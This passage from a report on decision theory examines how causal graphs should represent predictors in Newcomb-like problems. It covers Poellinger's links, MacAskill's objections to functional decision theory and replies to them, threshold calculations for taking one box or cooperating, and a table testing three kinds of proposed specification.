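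She may draw the link only if the variables correspond one-to-one and nobody can change one without changing the other. Poellinger applies it to synonyms, unit conversions, mathematical relations, and wholes and their parts, as when a man pushing a cart of hot dogs also moves the hot dogs. Predictions meet these conditions less well, because someone could bribe the predictor or alter her notes without affecting what the agent does, just as someone could tamper with the calculator in Mongolia without changing the display on Neptune. Only the stipulation that the predictor never fails rules this out.

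A predictor who is right 99% of the time does not meet the first condition. One could link the act to an ideal prediction and allow for errors between the ideal prediction and the one she writes down. But the ideal prediction would be hard to distinguish from the output of the agent's function, so the graph would in effect contain the logical node again.

In arithmetic, we could use the links to join 6288 + 1048 = 7336 to 7336 − 1048 = 6288 without deciding which is upstream. But the same reasoning would link every theorem to every other, because nobody can change one theorem separately from another. The result would be the same as merging provably equivalent statements into one node.

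Poellinger acknowledges that his links conflict with the Markov condition, because a variable can receive one value from its causes and another through a link. Suppose one variable is the smaller of two inputs, another is the larger of two different inputs, and a link requires the two variables to be equal. If the first pair of inputs is 0 and 0 and the second is 0 and 1, the equations set the first variable to 0 and the second to 1, which violates the link. He resolves such conflicts by treating some values as normal and letting an abnormal value override a normal one. If 0 is normal, both variables become 1. If two abnormal values conflict, he discards the model.

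Interventions avoid that conflict but create another problem. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's brain, so the graph has an arrow from the scan to the prediction. When the agent sets her act, the rules cut this arrow too. She must then imagine the same scan with a different prediction, even though the scan made the prediction reliable.

The hitchhiker would still have to decide whether to keep or forget her observation that she is in town. If a link joins her payment to the driver's prediction, setting the payment to "refuse" also sets the prediction to "refuse". In the graph, that prediction causes her to be left in the desert, which contradicts her observation.

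## Testing a specification: how the arrows change the decision

Two people can agree on a predictor's entire track record and still draw different graphs of how the predictor works. Suppose Fiona faces Newcomb's problem and doesn't know whether the predictor models her reasoning or only reads a sign of her character, such as a gene that people who take only box B usually carry. Both methods are right 99% of the time, but only the first justifies an arrow from Fiona's decision function to the prediction.

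### How likely the arrow has to be

Let *w* be the probability that the prediction depends on Fiona's function. If it does not, box B is full with some probability *f*, whatever she sets her function to return. Her expected payoffs are:

- Take only box B: *w* × $990,000 + (1 − *w*) × *f* × $1,000,000.
- Take both boxes: *w* × $11,000 + (1 − *w*) × (*f* × $1,000,000 + $1,000).

When we subtract the second from the first, *f* cancels and leaves $980,000*w* − $1,000. Taking only box B is therefore better when *w* is greater than 1,000/980,000, or about 0.001. (This threshold and the others below are this report's own calculations, not published results.) Fiona should leave the $1,000 behind even if she is 99% sure that the predictor only reads a gene.

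Now take a twin prisoner's dilemma with smaller differences between the payoffs. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating against a defector. With probability *w*, the twin's choice depends on the player's function and matches her choice. Otherwise, the twin cooperates with probability *f*, whatever the player does.

- Cooperate: 2*w* + (1 − *w*) × 2*f*.
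- Defect: *w* + (1 − *w*) × (3*f* + 1 − *f*) = *w* + (1 − *w*) × (2*f* + 1).

The difference is *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1, so cooperating is better only when *w* is greater than 0.5.

The thresholds differ because of the payoffs, not because one problem has a predictor and the other a twin. With Ada's payoffs, where mutual cooperation paid $1,000,000, the twins' threshold is also 0.001. If box A held $490,000, the threshold in Newcomb's problem would be 0.5.

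Newcomb's problem with its usual amounts is therefore a poor test of whether a specification finds real dependence. One that set *w* to 0.01 for an exact simulation would be badly wrong but would still recommend taking only box B. The same amounts make a much harder test of whether a specification excludes false dependence. In the smoking lesion case, Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000, with a 99% chance of cancer for people who have the lesion and 1% for everyone else. If cancer depended on the agent's function as the prediction does, the calculation would be the same as Fiona's. So an agent who smokes, as they recommend, must be about 99.9% sure that cancer does not depend on its function.

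In other problems, the agent must be almost certain that the arrow exists. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes two open boxes, one of which the agent must take. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. MacAskill says that functional decision theory recommends Left even though the agent can see the bomb, because if her function returned "Left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb. He considers this recommendation more implausible than any that causal or evidential decision theory makes.

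Suppose the agent values avoiding the fire at $10,000,000 and takes Left for nothing whenever it is empty. As in the problem with transparent boxes, she sets her response to seeing a bomb and keeps the probabilities she had before she looked. If the prediction does not depend on her function, let the bomb be there with probability one half. Ignoring the predictor's tiny error rate, her expected losses are:

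- Left: (1 − *w*) × 0.5 × $10,000,000 = $5,000,000 × (1 − *w*).
- Right: *w* × $100 + (1 − *w*) × 0.5 × $100 = $100*w* + $50 × (1 − *w*).

Left is better only when *w* is above about 0.99998, so someone who fully accepts the theory but thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the graph is wrong should pay the $100.

A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it was an empty box, the prediction depended on how the agent responds to an empty box. That response is a different node from her response to the bomb, because her function receives a different input. Her response to the bomb then has no arrow to the prediction, so she should take Right.

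### Predictors who simulate nothing

MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve anything like running the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor might ask only where the agent comes from. Or she might base her prediction on having painted a box in the agent's favourite colour. On what he considers the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats such links between prediction and choice as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. He thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the intuition for taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

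Demski replied that it isn't clear anyone should take only one box against such weak methods. He also suggested that nationality might not be a mere correlation. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is connected with why a Scottish agent takes both boxes. If she imagines taking only one, she should perhaps imagine that those 10% do too. He thought this change might be too small to affect the prediction.

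Whether the effect is too small to matter depends on the predictor's rule. If she fills the box for every Scot as long as most Scots take only one box, a rise in that share from 80% to 90% changes nothing, and the agent should take both. If the share rises from 45% to 55%, the predictor fills the box, and the agent should take only one. If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, the 10-point rise is worth $100,000, far more than the $1,000 in box A. So we can't dismiss a statistical predictor just because she runs no simulation. A specification has to include where her statistics came from and whether the people in them were reasoning as the agent does.

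*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a blog post from July 2026, takes a simpler view of the same case. An agent's choice does not determine her nationality, so a Scot who takes only one box is making a mistake. As Scots realise this, they will take both boxes and find box B full, because the predictor still expects them to take one. This can last only while the predictor relies on old records. Once her records include the Scots who changed their minds, her prediction depends on reasoning that the agent shares.

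### Turning a sign into a simulation

MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory relies on a sharp distinction that doesn't exist in the world. In the first of his two versions of the argument, a physical condition like the lesion makes people tend to take one box and also causes money to be in box B. The theory recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that the condition affects the box through another agent, who looks for the condition and puts the money in if she finds it. MacAskill presumes that a functional decision theorist would now recommend taking one box, and asks why adding an agent should matter so much, when she could be very simple or only half understand what she is doing.

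In *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5*, the blogger Heighn denies that the recommendation changes. Heighn argues that an agent who only looks at the lesion isn't modelling anyone's decision, so there is still no dependence. If the agent could infer the whole decision procedure from the lesion, which Heighn finds absurd, she could run that procedure, and the case would be Newcomb's problem. This answers the first version well, because neither the gene nor an observer who checks for it is a model of Fiona.

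The second version is harder to answer. The condition itself becomes more complicated in small steps until it is a predictor simulating the agent, with its accuracy held at 99% throughout. The theory recommends taking both boxes at the start and only one at the end, so at some step a tiny physical change must reverse the recommendation.

One reply is that dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares already allow a predictor's errors to weaken it, but the errors in MacAskill's sequence are equally common at every step, so they can't explain a change in dependence. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a measure that could vary between steps. The agent looks for a mapping between her decision process and some process in the world. She weights the mapping by the probability that it is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as a causal decision theorist would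 expect. That probability plays the same role as *w*.

The reply works well for one kind of sequence. Suppose the predictor draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 10,000. At step 10, she simulates the agent if the number is 10 or less, and otherwise reads the gene. *w* is then 0.001, so taking only box B is worth $20 less than taking both. At step 11, *w* is 0.0011, and taking only box B is worth $78 more. The recommendation changes abruptly, but an agent who chooses wrongly near the threshold loses very little. In the twin dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3, the same kind of lottery would change the recommendation at step 5,001, about halfway through.

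Demski makes a similar point about expected utility in general. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a slight change can reverse their ranking. He adds that causal decision theory has such reversals too, for example when a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent faces and someone slightly alters the coin's bias.

But the coin and the tickets both mix two mechanisms that we already know how to classify. MacAskill's sequence has a single mechanism that changes gradually, and we must assign a value of *w* to each stage. If computing the same function is all-or-nothing, *w* jumps from 0 to 1 at some step, and the advantage of taking only box B jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000. Demski's examples have no such jump in how much the choice matters.

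Physical causes can also have sudden effects of this size. Moving a wire a tiny distance can determine whether a switch sets off an alarm, but we can find the exact position where this changes by flipping the switch. An agent could be unsure where in MacAskill's sequence the function first appears, and her *w* would then rise gradually. That helps only if there is a fact about where it first appears, which MacAskill denies.

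The pragmatic version also keeps some abruptness. It gives no weight to a mapping that the agent can't construct or check, so even a gene that is 99.9% accurate has no effect on the decision. The post accepts this, and says that the recommendation can change more than once as the predictor improves. The agent should usually take both boxes if the predictor is a good judge of character, but only one if it runs a full simulation of her. If she later becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she should take one box there and both in reality.

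The advice about the perceptive person doesn't fit the post's own weighting, at least with the usual amounts. The post grants that the agent's decision process is really connected to such a person's prediction. If her choice raises the probability of a full box by even 0.2 percentage points, that is worth $2,000, more than the $1,000 she gives up by taking only box B, so she should take only box B.

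An experiment on artificial agents could estimate *w*. The post recommends randomised trials to check whether a supposed predictor is relying on a superficial correlation. One could take agents whose visible signs are already fixed, install a one-box program in a random half and a two-box program in the rest, and compare how often box B is full in each group. A difference of more than 0.001 would favour taking one box. But if about half of all boxes were full, each group would need around two million agents for a difference that small to be twice its standard error. The trial also replaces programs, so it would miss a predictor such as forecast(), which never consults the agent's code.

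### Five checks for a proposed specification

The table below applies three kinds of proposal to five cases. Program-based proposals replace the agent's code and rerun everything that uses it. Proof-order proposals base dependence on the length or order of proofs, and independence-based proposals base it on patterns in a reasoner's uncertainty. The first three cases use the twin dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3, and the last two use Newcomb's problem.

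| The other party | What a specification must output | Program-based | Proof-order | Independence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | The copy's choice changes with the agent's, so cooperate | Right if both machines call one shared function | Usually right if the agent's actual choice is hard to derive | Right while the agent is unsure of her choice |
| The same function in different code | The same as for an exact copy | Wrong, because the other program stays as it was | Finds a link if a short proof shows that the programs agree, but not its direction | Finds a link only if the agent has noticed that they agree |
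| A copy with a rare fault | The copy's choice matches with a probability just below 1, so cooperate | Right if the fault is separate from the shared function | No answer, because proofs do not supply the fault rate | Right while the agent is unsure of her choice |
| A predictor who proves a theorem about the agent without simulating her | The prediction changes with the agent's output, so take only box B | Wrong unless the predictor's program takes the agent's code as input | Wrong if the prediction comes earlier in the order | Finds a link if the agent knows of the proof, but perhaps not its direction |
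| A correlated trait that is no computation | The trait stays the same, so take both boxes | Right, because the trait never calls the function | Right by default, because no proof connects the trait to the output | No answer from the trait and the choice alone |

The required result in the second row follows Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, but someone who intervenes on programs would reject that result. *Cheating Death in Damascus* states a rule that covers every implementation of one function, yet it explains the agent's control over her twin by saying that they run the same algorithm. Ada and Cleo may share a function without sharing an algorithm, so whoever writes a specification has to choose between functions and algorithms.

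*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also suggests black-box testing, which could help with Cleo. Ada would run both programs on a wide variety of inputs, looking for one on which they differ. If she found none, she would provisionally treat the programs as equivalent over the range she had tested. This could give her a reasonable value of *w* without a proof.

In the third row, suppose that the copy does the opposite of what its program returns in a fraction *e* of its runs. Cooperating is then worth 2 × (1 − *e*), and defecting is worth 3*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*. Cooperating is better when *e* is below 0.25. If the fault occurs in one run in 100, the values are 1.98 and 1.02. Under a specification that required perfect agreement, that one run would make *w* equal 0, and the calculation would favor defecting.

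The fault could also be a bug that always gives a wrong answer on one particular input out of 100. Strictly speaking, the copy then computes a different function, and a program-based proposal would treat it as a separate program. But it behaves as before on the other 99 inputs, so the recommendation should be the same unless the agent knows she is facing the faulty input.

The theorem-prover in the fourth row should be compared with a predictor that guesses "both boxes" for everyone. Suppose the theorem-prover examines Fiona's code and proves that it returns "take both boxes". Both predictions are then correct, and neither predictor has simulated her. A specification must make the theorem-prover's prediction change with Fiona's output and keep the other prediction fixed. A program-based proposal can do this if the proof search is part of the program and reads Fiona's code as it runs. If the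 proof was finished last week and the program stores only its conclusion, the program represents both predictors the same way.

The trait in the last row is difficult for independence-based proposals because the correlation alone does not determine the arrow's direction. If the arrow ran from the choice to the gene, Fiona should take only box B. A second cause of her choice that is independent of the gene, such as her upbringing, can determine the direction, as the engine fault did for the storm and the late flight. Fiona must also cut the arrow from the gene when she sets her function's output, for the same reason that Cheryl should treat eating a banana as an intervention.

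A specification must also keep unrelated facts fixed in every row. MacAskill says that when he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines very different laws of nature, with no atoms or electrons. Such a world contains nothing of value, so every option an agent compared this way would be worth nothing.

The unrelated facts include the agent's other decisions, as Schwarz pointed out. Suppose that today Fiona faces the predictor who guesses "both boxes" for everyone, and tomorrow she faces a full simulation. She should take both boxes today and only box B tomorrow, when her expected payoff will be $990,000. If supposing that she takes both boxes today also changed tomorrow's output, taking both today would appear to cost her $979,000. She would then give up $1,000 today, even though today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's. Yet if the two days differed only in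 the number on the door, the two outputs should change together. A specification needs a rule for separating these cases, and someone has to write that rule before seeing the payoffs.
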